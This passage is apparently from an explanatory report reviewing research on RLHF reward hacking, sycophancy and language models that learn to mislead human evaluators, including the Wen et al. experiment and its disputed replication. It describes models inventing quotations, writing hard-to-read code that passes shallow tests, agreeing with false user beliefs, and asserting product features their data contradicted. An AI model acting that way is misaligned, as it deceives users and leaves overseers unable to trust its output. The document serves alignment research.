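The size of the change also depends on the starting model. Suppose every agreeing reply gets the same 0.2 bonus as before and β is still 0.1. If the starting model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time, the optimal policy agrees about 65% of the time. If it starts at 1%, the rate rises to about 7%. Shapira and colleagues point out that the reward has little to amplify when a model almost always gives the same answer, whatever the user believes.

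Strong optimisation can increase agreement even when the reward model scores corrections higher on average. Suppose every correcting reply scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing replies score 0 and the tenth, an exceptionally charming one, scores 5. Corrections have the higher average score, 1 against 0.5. With β at 10, they also have the higher average weight, so agreement falls. With β at 1, which means stronger optimisation, the average weight is about 2.7 for corrections and 15.7 for agreeing replies, so agreement rises steeply. Shapira and colleagues give a counterexample of this form, in which rare high scores reverse the direction of change. A developer who checks only average rewards could miss this reversal.

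They also traced the reward gap back to the raters. If the Bradley-Terry model describes raters' choices correctly, the average reward for agreement exceeds the average for correction exactly when the log-odds that raters choose agreement, averaged over pairs with one reply of each kind, are positive. (The log-odds of an outcome are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that it happens to the probability that it doesn't.)

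A simple count of wins can give the opposite result. Suppose 90% of agreeing replies beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so absurd that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins about 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are slightly negative because strong disapproval of the few absurd replies outweighs the mild preference for the rest. The reward therefore slightly favors correction.

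Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favor agreement because it feels more supportive and because they sometimes share the prompt writer's mistaken belief. They conjecture that the second reason matters most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, because the reply then endorses or corrects the rater's own belief. If so, ratings from users would produce more sycophancy than ratings from separate annotators, but the researchers didn't test this.

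They tested whether existing reward models favor agreement. They added a mistaken user belief to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure" after a question about whether muscle can turn into fat. In a second version, the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies after being told to support the user's position and 64 after being told to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the replies.

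On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average reward. These reward models scored correction higher on most prompts, so they don't simply reward agreement, and the pressure to agree matters only on prompts where the model might plausibly do so. But 30–40% is a large share for questions where the user is supposed to be wrong.

Next, they tested whether this gap predicts the effect of optimisation. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N replies and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. As N grew, agreement increased on the prompts where the reward model had scored agreement higher and decreased on the others. A model trained further with PPO also agreed with users' mistakes more often than the supervised model it started from.

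The best-of-N result is stronger evidence for the predicted direction than the 30–40% figure is for how common the problem is. The two sets of replies came from different instructions, and the supportive ones may have been more encouraging or less hedged. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have responded partly to style, and they didn't control for length or sentiment. One of their sample prompts asks for the model's favourite colour, so there is no factual error to correct.

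They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of replies that endorse a false belief. They prove which penalty stops agreement from rising above the starting model's rate while changing the trained policy as little as possible. For a uniform bonus of 0.2, the penalty is exactly 0.2. In practice, developers would need a reliable way to detect agreement during training, including implied agreement, and the model might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The penalty also wouldn't affect other persuasive features, such as the false precision of the tenant's thirty-day answer.

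### What a frozen reward model rewards

No rater reads the replies while the policy trains against a frozen reward model, but the policy can still get a high score for text that would have persuaded raters. The trained model starts to affect people later, when someone reads its replies.

The reward model also makes mistakes of its own. Let q(x, y) be the score that raters would give a reply if they had all the relevant facts and time to consider them. Let h(x, y) be the score they actually give after reading it, and let r̂(x, y) be the reward model's prediction. The total error then has two parts:

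r̂ − q = (r̂ − h) + (h − q)

The difference r̂ − h is the reward model's error in predicting the raters. A policy can exploit it with text that no person would find convincing, which is reward hacking without influence over people. The difference h − q is the raters' own error, and it includes their approval of the confident thirty-day answer.

More comparisons and a better reward model can reduce the error in predicting raters' judgments, but a reward model that predicted them perfectly would still reproduce all the raters' mistakes. Reducing those mistakes requires better-informed raters or a different source of reward.

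To find out which error a policy has exploited, developers can show its replies to new raters and check the answers independently. If the reward model's scores have risen but raters' approval hasn't, the policy has learned to produce text that only the reward model overrates. If approval has also risen while accuracy has stayed the same, the replies have become more appealing to people, which could reflect better writing as well as misleading writing. To tell these apart, developers need the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters approve.

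### When a model's own replies shape its reward

Reward models can acquire preferences that the raters never had. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) showed how this can happen when the replies that raters compare come from the model being trained. A comparison records which reply the rater preferred but not why. If the model's better replies tend to share some unrelated feature, the reward model may learn to reward that feature along with the quality.

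Hahm and colleagues built such a model deliberately. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", it gave either a good reply that mentioned "AI" or a poor reply that didn't. GPT-4.1 then stood in for human annotators and ranked four replies to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness. The highest- and lowest-ranked replies to each prompt became a training pair. Only the preferred reply mentioned "AI" in 41% of pairs, and only the rejected reply did in 0.12%. A survey of human raters found a similar imbalance, 36% versus 1.3%.

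These raters were right that the replies they preferred were better. Hahm and colleagues tested what the reward model had learned from them by giving it pairs of replies with similar content, one with the word "AI" and one without. It scored the version with "AI" higher in 76.9% of cases. GPT-4.1, whose rankings had supplied the training data, preferred the version without the word in 79.4% of such pairs. The reward model had therefore learned a preference opposite to its rater's, which is a prediction error rather than a sign that the rater was misled.

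Training then amplified the feature. About 19% of the model's replies to a general set of prompts mentioned "AI" before training, and all of them did after PPO. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, had the same result. Selecting the best of 16 replies raised the share from 20% to 60%. In other versions of the experiment, this kind of selection amplified sexist claims, promotion of brands such as Nike and Tesla, and expressions of a wish to keep existing.

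A less biased reward model didn't solve the problem. Hahm and colleagues tried four independent reward models, all of which gave higher scores to replies without the word "AI" when the content was similar. Best-of-N selection with these models still increased the word's frequency, because the good candidate replies were the ones that contained it. The increase disappeared when the researchers made replies with and without the word about equally good. When replies with the word were slightly better, the increase returned, and the share of replies containing it rose from 11% to 33%.

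The same process could affect persuasive features. Suppose a model's clearest answers to legal questions are also its most assertive. If raters choose them for their clarity, their choices will also favor assertiveness, and the reward model might then favor an assertive answer even when it's no clearer than the alternative. This could happen even if no rater finds assertiveness convincing. One-step credit doesn't prevent it, because the model's replies still affect the reward used in later training, even though no reply earns credit for that effect and the model needn't be aware of it.

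How much of this happens in ordinary training is unknown. Hahm and colleagues trained the link between quality and the word "AI" into the model and leave open whether such links arise naturally. They also tested whether the biased comparisons could affect models without the built-in link. PPO raised the share of replies that mentioned "AI" from 10% to 21% in one such model and from 11% to 15% in another, much smaller increases than in the original model. In a separate test on the original model, best-of-N selection strongly amplified the use of the word when only 5% of the comparisons favored it.

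Collecting new comparisons from the trained model helped only slowly. In each of the first three rounds, the word spread rapidly. By then, most new pairs had the word in both replies, so those pairs did not train the reward model to favor it further. By the fifth round, the spread had slowed considerably, but the quality of the replies also improved more slowly in that round. Three reward models designed to resist reward hacking did no better. One let the word spread to every reply, and the other two limited its spread but produced much smaller gains in quality.

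## The experiment on misleading human evaluators and its failed replication

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used 45 paid evaluators to measure the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people approved, before and after RLHF. In all three settings, the evaluators approved the trained model's answers more often, although it was hardly more accurate. They also approved a far larger share of its wrong answers.

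Wen and colleagues presented the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. That December, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training code could explain much of the effect. They had originally meant to build on the experiment. Carroll also led the work on Bob and the conspiracy content, so he doesn't doubt that RLHF can reward influence, and the dispute is about whether this experiment shows it.

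Wen and colleagues gave the name U-Sophistry to cases where a model becomes better at convincing people it is right when it is wrong, without its developers intending this. They contrast it with I-Sophistry, where researchers cause misleading behaviour on purpose, for example by telling a model to deceive people, fine-tuning it on malicious examples or designing a reward that they expect it to exploit. Wen and colleagues wanted to show that "standard, innocuous practices" could produce the same behaviour. Much of the later argument is about whether their own training was standard and innocuous.

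### Three rewards

Their hypothesis involves three scores for the same reply, which correspond to q, h and r̂ in the breakdown of reward-model error above. Here the true reward, R*, depends on whether the answer is correct. The human reward, R_human, is the verdict of a person with limited time, and the training reward, R_train, is the automatic score that training increases.

Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether reward hacking against R_train would also raise R_human without a matching rise in R*. For that to happen, whatever the model learns from an automatic score must also work on people who had no part in its training.

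### The tasks and the training

Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known answers. One used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answers. The researchers reduced the four choices for each question to the correct one and the most popular wrong one. The model had to pick one and argue for it.

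APPS is a set of programming problems. For each problem, the model had to write a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's unit tests (34 on average). A unit test runs a program on a particular input and checks the output.

For QuALITY, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on 531 examples of answers with arguments. For APPS, they fine-tuned Deepseek-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter coding model, on 2,148 reference solutions. They then used PPO to train the QuALITY model on 8,525 questions and the APPS model on 2,165 programming problems.

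They trained the question-answering model in two ways. One used a task-specific reward model trained on people's verdicts on answers to QuALITY questions, each with an argument written by a person or GPT-4. The other used a general reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, read replies from two models and pick the better one.

The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for APPS, so they wrote a rule to imitate how people check code. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the rule gave a program 1 point if it passed the problem's two simplest unit tests and 0 otherwise. The rule's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts. Those verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with one another and only 0.49 with true correctness, so the rule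 predicted them better than true correctness did.

No person rated the model's replies during training in any of the three settings. Both reward models had been trained to predict human judgements collected earlier and were then frozen, and the programming reward was a fixed rule. The experiment therefore tests whether training on a stand-in for human raters produces replies that mislead human raters.

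### What the evaluators did

For QuALITY, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They started with 45 and dropped those who did badly in a practice round, particularly anyone who simply agreed with the model. For APPS, they kept 10 of 20 students with Python experience, mostly from computer science and electronic engineering courses.

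Evaluators of QuALITY answers saw the question, the full passage, both options and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was correct. Those who evaluated programs had ten minutes and could write tests and run the code. Evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and none of them judged the same question twice.

Evaluators rated their confidence that an answer was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The researchers counted only ratings above 50% as approval, so 50%, or "unsure", counted as disapproval. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. For programs, a fully confident verdict paid $9 if correct and $1 if wrong, while "unsure" paid $2. An evaluator with no idea could therefore expect $5 from a fully confident guess, so Wen and colleagues warn against reading the confidence figures as true probabilities. But the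 payments were the same for both versions of the model, so they don't explain the difference between the two.

The researchers chose 250 test questions for each task. On 200 of these, the two versions were either both right or both wrong, in equal numbers, and on the other 50 only one was right. The researchers reweighted the results to represent an ordinary mix of questions. The false positive rate comes only from questions that both versions got wrong, about 100 in each setting. This makes the comparison fairer, because training can't change the rate by changing which questions the model gets wrong.

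### The results

The table gives the results for the three settings.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

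The error rate includes both wrong answers that evaluators approved and right answers that they rejected. After training with the task-specific reward model, it was higher than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

We can use these figures to estimate where the extra approval came from. As before, p is the model's accuracy, a is the share of right answers that people approve and f is the share of wrong answers that they approve. If p stays the same, then:

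change in approval + change in error rate = 2(1 − p) · change in f

change in approval − change in error rate = 2p · change in a

In each setting, the trained model became more persuasive mainly where it was wrong. For programs, the two changes are almost identical (14.3 and 14.4 points), so *a* hardly changed, and nearly all the extra approval went to wrong programs. For the general reward model, with accuracy at about 50%, approval rose by about 17 points for wrong answers and 2 points for right ones. For the task-specific reward model, it rose by about 22 points for wrong answers and fell by about 10 for right ones. These estimates cover the ordinary mix of questions, so they differ somewhat from the false positive rates in the table.

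Wen and colleagues checked whether a few gullible evaluators could have caused the result. The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% for programs. Paired t-tests, which compare each evaluator's error rates on the two versions, gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. The programming result is the weakest because it comes from ten people, only just meets the usual threshold of 0.05 and would miss the stricter threshold that statisticians often use for three tests. The t-tests also treat evaluators as the only source of chance variation, so they can't show how much retraining the models would change the results.

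Evaluators put at least as much effort into judging the trained models as the original ones. They used the full three minutes on QuALITY answers from both versions. They spent an average of 558 seconds on programs from the trained model, compared with 540 on programs from the original, and wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs.

### How wrong answers got past the evaluators

Both versions of the QuALITY model invented evidence, but the trained one did it more convincingly. One question was about the effect of redirecting funds towards open-access journals. The original model gave a general explanation for its wrong answer. The trained model gave the same wrong answer but supported it with what looked like quotations from the passage, full of figures about billions of dollars in economic benefits. An evaluator agreed with the trained model's answer and cited the statistics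 as a reason.

The trained model also picked real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, which made the error harder for evaluators to catch by checking the text. The original model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its mistakes in reasoning were less obvious.

The programs became harder to read. Wrong programs from the trained model had fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job) and more complicated branching. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic relied on the three to five tests they wrote, and the wrong programs often passed all of them. The trained model also avoided some mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

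In one case, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but an evaluator spotted the mistake in a short, clearly named function. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% and had no such function. The evaluator accepted it because it passed every test the evaluator wrote, so a rater in this position would have rewarded the worse program.

The evidence for these tactics comes from individual cases and evaluators' comments, although the researchers also measured the structure of the wrong programs. The cases show how the model misled people but not how often it used each tactic. They also don't show that the model intended to deceive, because a reward for passing simple tests can produce such programs without that intention.

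### Trying to detect the misleading answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether developers could find misleading answers by examining the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They adapted a method called probing, in which a simple classifier learns to recognize a property from those numbers. Earlier researchers had used a probe to detect flawed code from "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to write such code when a trigger appears in the prompt. That probe scored 99.3% on a measure where guessing scores 50% and perfect detection scores 100%. On the RLHF-trained model, Wen and colleagues' best probe did little better than guessing.

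They conclude that unintended sophistry may differ from the kind that researchers deliberately build in, so a detector that works for one may fail for the other. But the trained model may simply have had no internal sign that its answer was wrong. A probe has something definite to find in a sleeper agent, which has learned two kinds of behaviour and a trigger that switches between them, but perhaps not in a model that has only learned to write in ways that score well.

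### Training on true correctness

In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues replaced the flawed rewards with R*, which rewarded the question-answering model only for choosing the correct option and the programming model only for passing every unit test. On 160 of the 250 questions, accuracy increased, while human approval rose slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than with the flawed rewards.

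This supports the claim that the choice of reward, not PPO training in general, made the difference. The comparison is less clear for QuALITY, because the control reward ignored the quality of the argument. Evaluators often found the arguments unconvincing and answered "unsure", which the researchers counted as disapproval. Some of the lower false positive rate may therefore reflect weak arguments. For programs, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

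### What the models could read

Chandna and colleagues reran the original code for QuALITY with the general reward model and got the same result for the automatic scores, with the training reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. They also found that the trained model chose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Wen and colleagues hadn't known that their published model from before RLHF already chose B in 88.5% of cases. In the rerun, the model had practically stopped choosing between answers, so training could improve only its arguments.

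They traced this to the code, which cut each story to at most 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to identify the correct answer unambiguously. It judged that 88.6% of the shortened stories in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set lacked this information. With the full stories, GPT-4o answered 95% and 92% of the questions correctly, so it could do the task, but nobody checked its judgements about missing information against human ones.

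If those figures are right, a perfect reader who guessed whenever the story was insufficient would get only about 56% of the training questions right. A model that started at about 52% had almost no room to improve, so the finding that RLHF barely raised accuracy is only weak evidence about RLHF. In the approval formula, p was nearly fixed, so the model could gain approval only through its arguments.

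The control experiment complicates this slightly, because accuracy on QuALITY did increase when Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly. If they used the same shortened stories in that experiment, the model could still learn something about which answers were right, perhaps from the wording of the options, but it did not learn even that from the flawed rewards.

Wen and colleagues defend the shortened stories as realistic in a reply that appears only in the version of the critique on the web forum LessWrong. They point out that popular training software often cuts long inputs. They accept that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic may have enough computing power to avoid this, but say that many others may not. Llama 2 could process only 4,096 tokens at a time, so some shortening was unavoidable, but the limit in the code was less than an eighth of that. The reply gives a reason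 to think that some developers make the same mistake, but it doesn't show that developers who avoid it would get the same result.

### What the reward models could read

The other main criticism concerns the reward models, which never received the story. They scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself. The task-specific reward model was also trained on human verdicts without the story. Neither model could check a quotation or determine which option the story supported, so fluent but made-up evidence could score as well as accurate evidence.

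Wen and colleagues reply that they withheld the passage deliberately to imitate weak supervision, because real people with little time can't check a long article for every answer. They cite earlier research on debate, in which judges also lacked the full text. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other help, including a tool that confirmed whether quotations were genuine.

The evaluators' results give some support to both sides. Before RLHF, people given the passage and three minutes judged about 57% to 59% of QuALITY answers correctly. That is better than guessing, so a reward model without the passage is a cruder judge than a hurried person who has it. But it isn't much better than guessing, and the reply is right that having the text doesn't guarantee that a rater can use it.

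Chandna and colleagues also say that the original paper never mentions these limits. An appendix table does omit the story from the task-specific reward model's inputs, but it also omits the story from the language model's inputs, even though the language model received part of it. Readers therefore couldn't have worked out from the table what each model received.

Chandna and colleagues conclude that the experiment is closer to I-Sophistry. Wen and colleagues reply that they never told the model to deceive anyone, fine-tuned it on deception or explicitly rewarded deception. They argue that not every result of exploiting a flawed reward is intended, and that the effect on people was unintended because the flaws in their rewards differed enough from human weaknesses. They also say that intention is a matter of degree, and describe the work as a model organism, a system that researchers give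 a known flaw so they can study its effects.

The word "unintended" is defensible, since nobody involved seems to have wanted the model to mislead people. "Standard" is harder to defend, because a developer who wanted a model to answer questions about documents would normally give it the documents. This matters because the paper's importance came largely from its claim to have used an ordinary training process.

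### The repaired experiment

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the QuALITY setting that used the general reward model. They gave both the model and the reward model the full story, which required replacing Llama 2 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which can process 128,000 tokens. They had the model reason before choosing an answer, whereas the original model had answered first and then justified its choice. They also used new prompts that told both the model and the reward model that a checker would mark which quotations appeared in the story.

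With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. (A training curve in the appendix runs from 36% to 70%.) The training reward also rose. Given enough information, the model earned more reward by answering correctly, as we would expect from the approval formula if the reward could distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

To find out how much the missing text mattered, Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the new model and prompts but restored the original limits on what the model and reward model could read. Accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. It was far higher in the fully repaired version, which suggests that access to the story accounted for most of the improvement.

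Chandna and colleagues also say that reward hacking had already disappeared in this version, meaning that accuracy no longer fell as the training reward rose. But Wen and colleagues' claim requires only that approval rise without a matching gain in accuracy, and they define reward hacking as a rise in the training reward without a rise in the true reward. Chandna and colleagues say that the training reward rose in their runs. If it also rose in this version while accuracy barely changed, the result fits that definition.

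The same result also conflicts with one of the critique's conclusions. Chandna and colleagues write that the reward hacking in the original simulation was entirely due to the missing text. But when they left the text out again, the fall in accuracy didn't return. By their own definition, the older model or the older prompts must have contributed. They acknowledge that they didn't separate those two causes, and argue that either one would show the original result to be fragile. Each run took about three days on eight high-end graphics processors, and their academic budget was limited.

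Chandna and colleagues ran no human study. They argue that a model probably has to exploit the reward model before it can exploit people, so a repair that removes the first problem should remove the second. That argument is reasonable for average accuracy, but it doesn't address the 28% of questions that the repaired model still got wrong. Nobody knows whether those wrong answers had become more convincing.

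If people approved 70.2% of the wrong answers, the highest false positive rate in the original experiment, about 20% of all answers would be both wrong and approved. The figure is about 24% for a model that is right 49% of the time and has the original false positive rate of 46.7%. Under these assumptions, training would produce fewer misleading answers overall but make each remaining error harder to catch. Whether U-Sophistry still appears after the repair therefore depends on a false positive rate that neither group measured.

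### The programming experiment

The programming setting had similar but milder faults. The code cut problem descriptions to 384 tokens and limited each program to the same length. Chandna and colleagues estimate that this shortened 30% to 35% of the descriptions. They suggest that the model may have written dense programs to fit the limit, or complicated ones to cover requirements missing from the description. Either could explain why evaluators found the programs harder to read.

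They didn't repair or retrain this model, and they say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. The reply defends shortened inputs in general but doesn't discuss the programming limits separately. The evidence also supports a simpler explanation that doesn't depend on shortened descriptions. The reward counted only the two easiest tests, and the model learned to write wrong programs that passed easy tests, including new ones that evaluators wrote themselves.

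The reward's simplicity is a reason for caution, because a developer who had all the official tests, as Wen and colleagues did, would normally use more than two. Their rule stands in for the many programming tasks that have no complete set of tests, where a person tries a few inputs and decides. It agreed well with evaluators' verdicts, so it is a fair imitation of that situation. The programming experiment is therefore better evidence than the QuALITY experiments that a reward based on shallow checking can produce work that passes shallow checking by people, though it had only ten evaluators.

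### How much of the result survives

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the human measurements. People who had the passage, or could run the code, approved the trained models' replies more often than the originals', though the trained models were hardly more accurate. If their verdicts had been the reward, the trained models would have scored between 6 and 14 points higher. This is direct evidence that a rating given within minutes of reading can reward misleading replies, even when the episode ends with the rating.

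The experiment is weaker evidence about where training leads. In the QuALITY settings, the model had little chance to become more accurate, so the experiment couldn't show whether it would have become persuasive rather than accurate if both had been possible. In the one setting that has been repaired, the model became more accurate. The original increases of about 24 points in the false positive rate aren't reliable estimates for well-built training on documents.

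Chandna and colleagues limit their own conclusion in a similar way. They say that optimising for human feedback clearly creates incentives to mislead people, and that this has happened in deployed products trained on feedback from users. They doubt that this experiment shows how strongly those incentives operate in ordinary training on annotators' ratings, but they consider the risk plausible, especially for future models.

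Causes other than the missing text can also produce the pattern that Wen and colleagues reported. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes training against language models that judged answers without an answer key. A reply earned the reward only if it satisfied all three judges. Across three training runs, the average share of wrong answers that the judges accepted rose from 41.2% to 73.3%, while true accuracy stayed the same. A judge that wasn't used in training also accepted more wrong answers, up from 56% to 85%.

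One of the judges could solve the problems itself. When it had to commit to its own answer before scoring the reply, it accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers in a test of 128 examples, even though it could still read the reply. Its earlier mistakes came from judging finished answers by how plausible they looked. The result shows that training can make wrong answers more convincing to a capable judge, including one that played no part in the training. The judges were language models, so people might respond differently.

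## Other evidence on what raters reward and what makes them harder to mislead

Training can teach a model to mislead raters only if raters score some misleading replies above honest ones, and training then finds such replies and makes them more common. Wen and colleagues tried to show both in the experiment whose training is now disputed. Most other researchers have studied one or the other, and they have found much more evidence that people reward misleading text than that training makes it more common as a result.

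### Confident replies and the errors they hide

The rater accepted the tenant's thirty-day answer partly because it sounded certain. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how well a confident style hides mistakes. They had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions that set the style, such as authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain. Paid annotators then marked factual errors and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers annotated 300 of the replies themselves to estimate the true error rates.

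| Style of reply | Replies with factual errors, according to annotators | Replies with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The annotators ranked the three styles in exactly the wrong order, finding the fewest errors in the assertive replies, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' subset had only about 60 replies in each style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could be chance. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be chance, although the researchers knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their annotations weren't strictly unbiased. The cautious replies also tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes.

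A separate group of annotators gave each reply an overall score from 1 to 5. These scores correlated with perceived assertiveness at 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues couldn't tell whether assertiveness raised the scores or good replies seemed more assertive. Of the specific faults they had compared with overall scores in an earlier round, refusing to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. The instruction to be cautious raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so a model that expresses doubt by declining to answer may lose more approval than one that guesses wrongly.

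### Agreement with the user

Raters may also favor replies that agree with the person who wrote the prompt. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this on 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled each pair of replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, and a statistical model predicted the raters' choices from the labels. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features. Raters also tended to favor the more truthful reply. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

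The researchers then collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. For each, they generated 4,096 replies that agreed with the user and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic model, scored that reply above a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. The 95% figure may therefore reflect the brevity of the corrections as much as a tendency to reward agreement.

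Crowdworkers without internet access compared the agreeing replies with the explained corrections. They mostly chose the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. None of them had stated the misconceptions themselves, so the agreeing replies didn't flatter them. They made mistakes because they couldn't tell a convincing falsehood from the truth when both were argued well, and an annotator in the tenant's case is in the same position.

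*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets, including HH-RLHF. Because agreement is appropriate when the user is right, a language model judged whether each user's claim was valid. It also placed each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. The model's verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched those of a human majority in 92% of 299 test cases. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable, in percentage points.

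| User's claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In many pairs, the two replies were equally agreeable. Where one was more agreeable, it won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. This preference is weak, and the figures for valid factual claims show that part of it is deserved. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that models flatter users because annotators generally like agreement. But they audited the ratings without training a model on them, and the theory of amplified sycophancy shows how optimisation can turn a weak preference into a strong tendency.

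The exception is Chatbot Arena, where raters favored agreement most strongly when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid. These raters were judging replies to their own prompts. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers only imagined having written the requests, and Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. The pattern fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people are worse at judging replies that endorse their own mistakes, but doesn't confirm it, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions.

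### How persuasive current models are

Most of the replies in these datasets came from models that are now old. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them, and rated it again.

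The AI systems raised agreement by about 14 points compared with a chat about something else. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by about 8 points after choosing the topics and being paid to research them. After eight hours of coaching with the AI system that had beaten them, the debaters reached just under 10 points. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to charity and raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

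The AI system's advantage over the coached debaters seems to come from how much information it gives. When the researchers limited it to short messages at human typing speed, it did no better than the debaters. The limits cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the people and systems tested, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments that also found that factual richness mattered more than personalisation or model size.

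An emphatic tone didn't explain the result, because the AI systems used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders did. This qualifies the finding about assertive replies. In the tenant's case, the section number and the list of complaint steps may have contributed as much to the approval as the confident tone did.

Participants rated their conversation partners afterwards, which comes close to what a rater does, although they weren't rating replies for training and the systems had instructions to persuade them. On a 100-point scale, they scored the unrestricted AI system about 12 points higher than the restricted one for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' suspicion that their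 partner had made things up. Using such ratings as a reward would encourage replies packed with claims and do little to discourage false claims.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later. Among those who responded, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Raters who score a reply within minutes of reading it therefore do so while this kind of influence is near its strongest.

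### Whether training finds what raters reward

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that training takes advantage of such weaknesses. The paper uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech indifferent to the truth. In the main experiment, an assistant helped a buyer choose among three products. The assistant had a table of product features, but the buyer could see only the prices. For the cheapest product, the researchers varied whether the table listed the feature the buyer wanted as present, listed it as absent or left it out.

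One study compared an 8-billion-parameter model before and after RLHF that rewarded users' immediate satisfaction. When a table of a product's features left one out, the share of replies claiming that the product had it rose from 20.9% to 84.5% after the training. When the table listed the feature as absent, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Over 80% of the trained model's replies received the highest satisfaction rating.

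The missing text that undermined Wen and colleagues' reading experiment can't explain this result. The assistant had the information and contradicted it. Liang and colleagues also tested whether training had confused the model about the facts. They asked it multiple-choice questions to find the probability p that it assigned to each statement, recorded whether it asserted the statement to the user (y = 1) or denied it (y = 0), and calculated:

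Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between p and y|

The index is 0 when the model's claims follow its estimates perfectly (or reverse them perfectly, as a consistent liar's would) and 1 when the two are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 after training. The researchers conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth but not much more confused about it.

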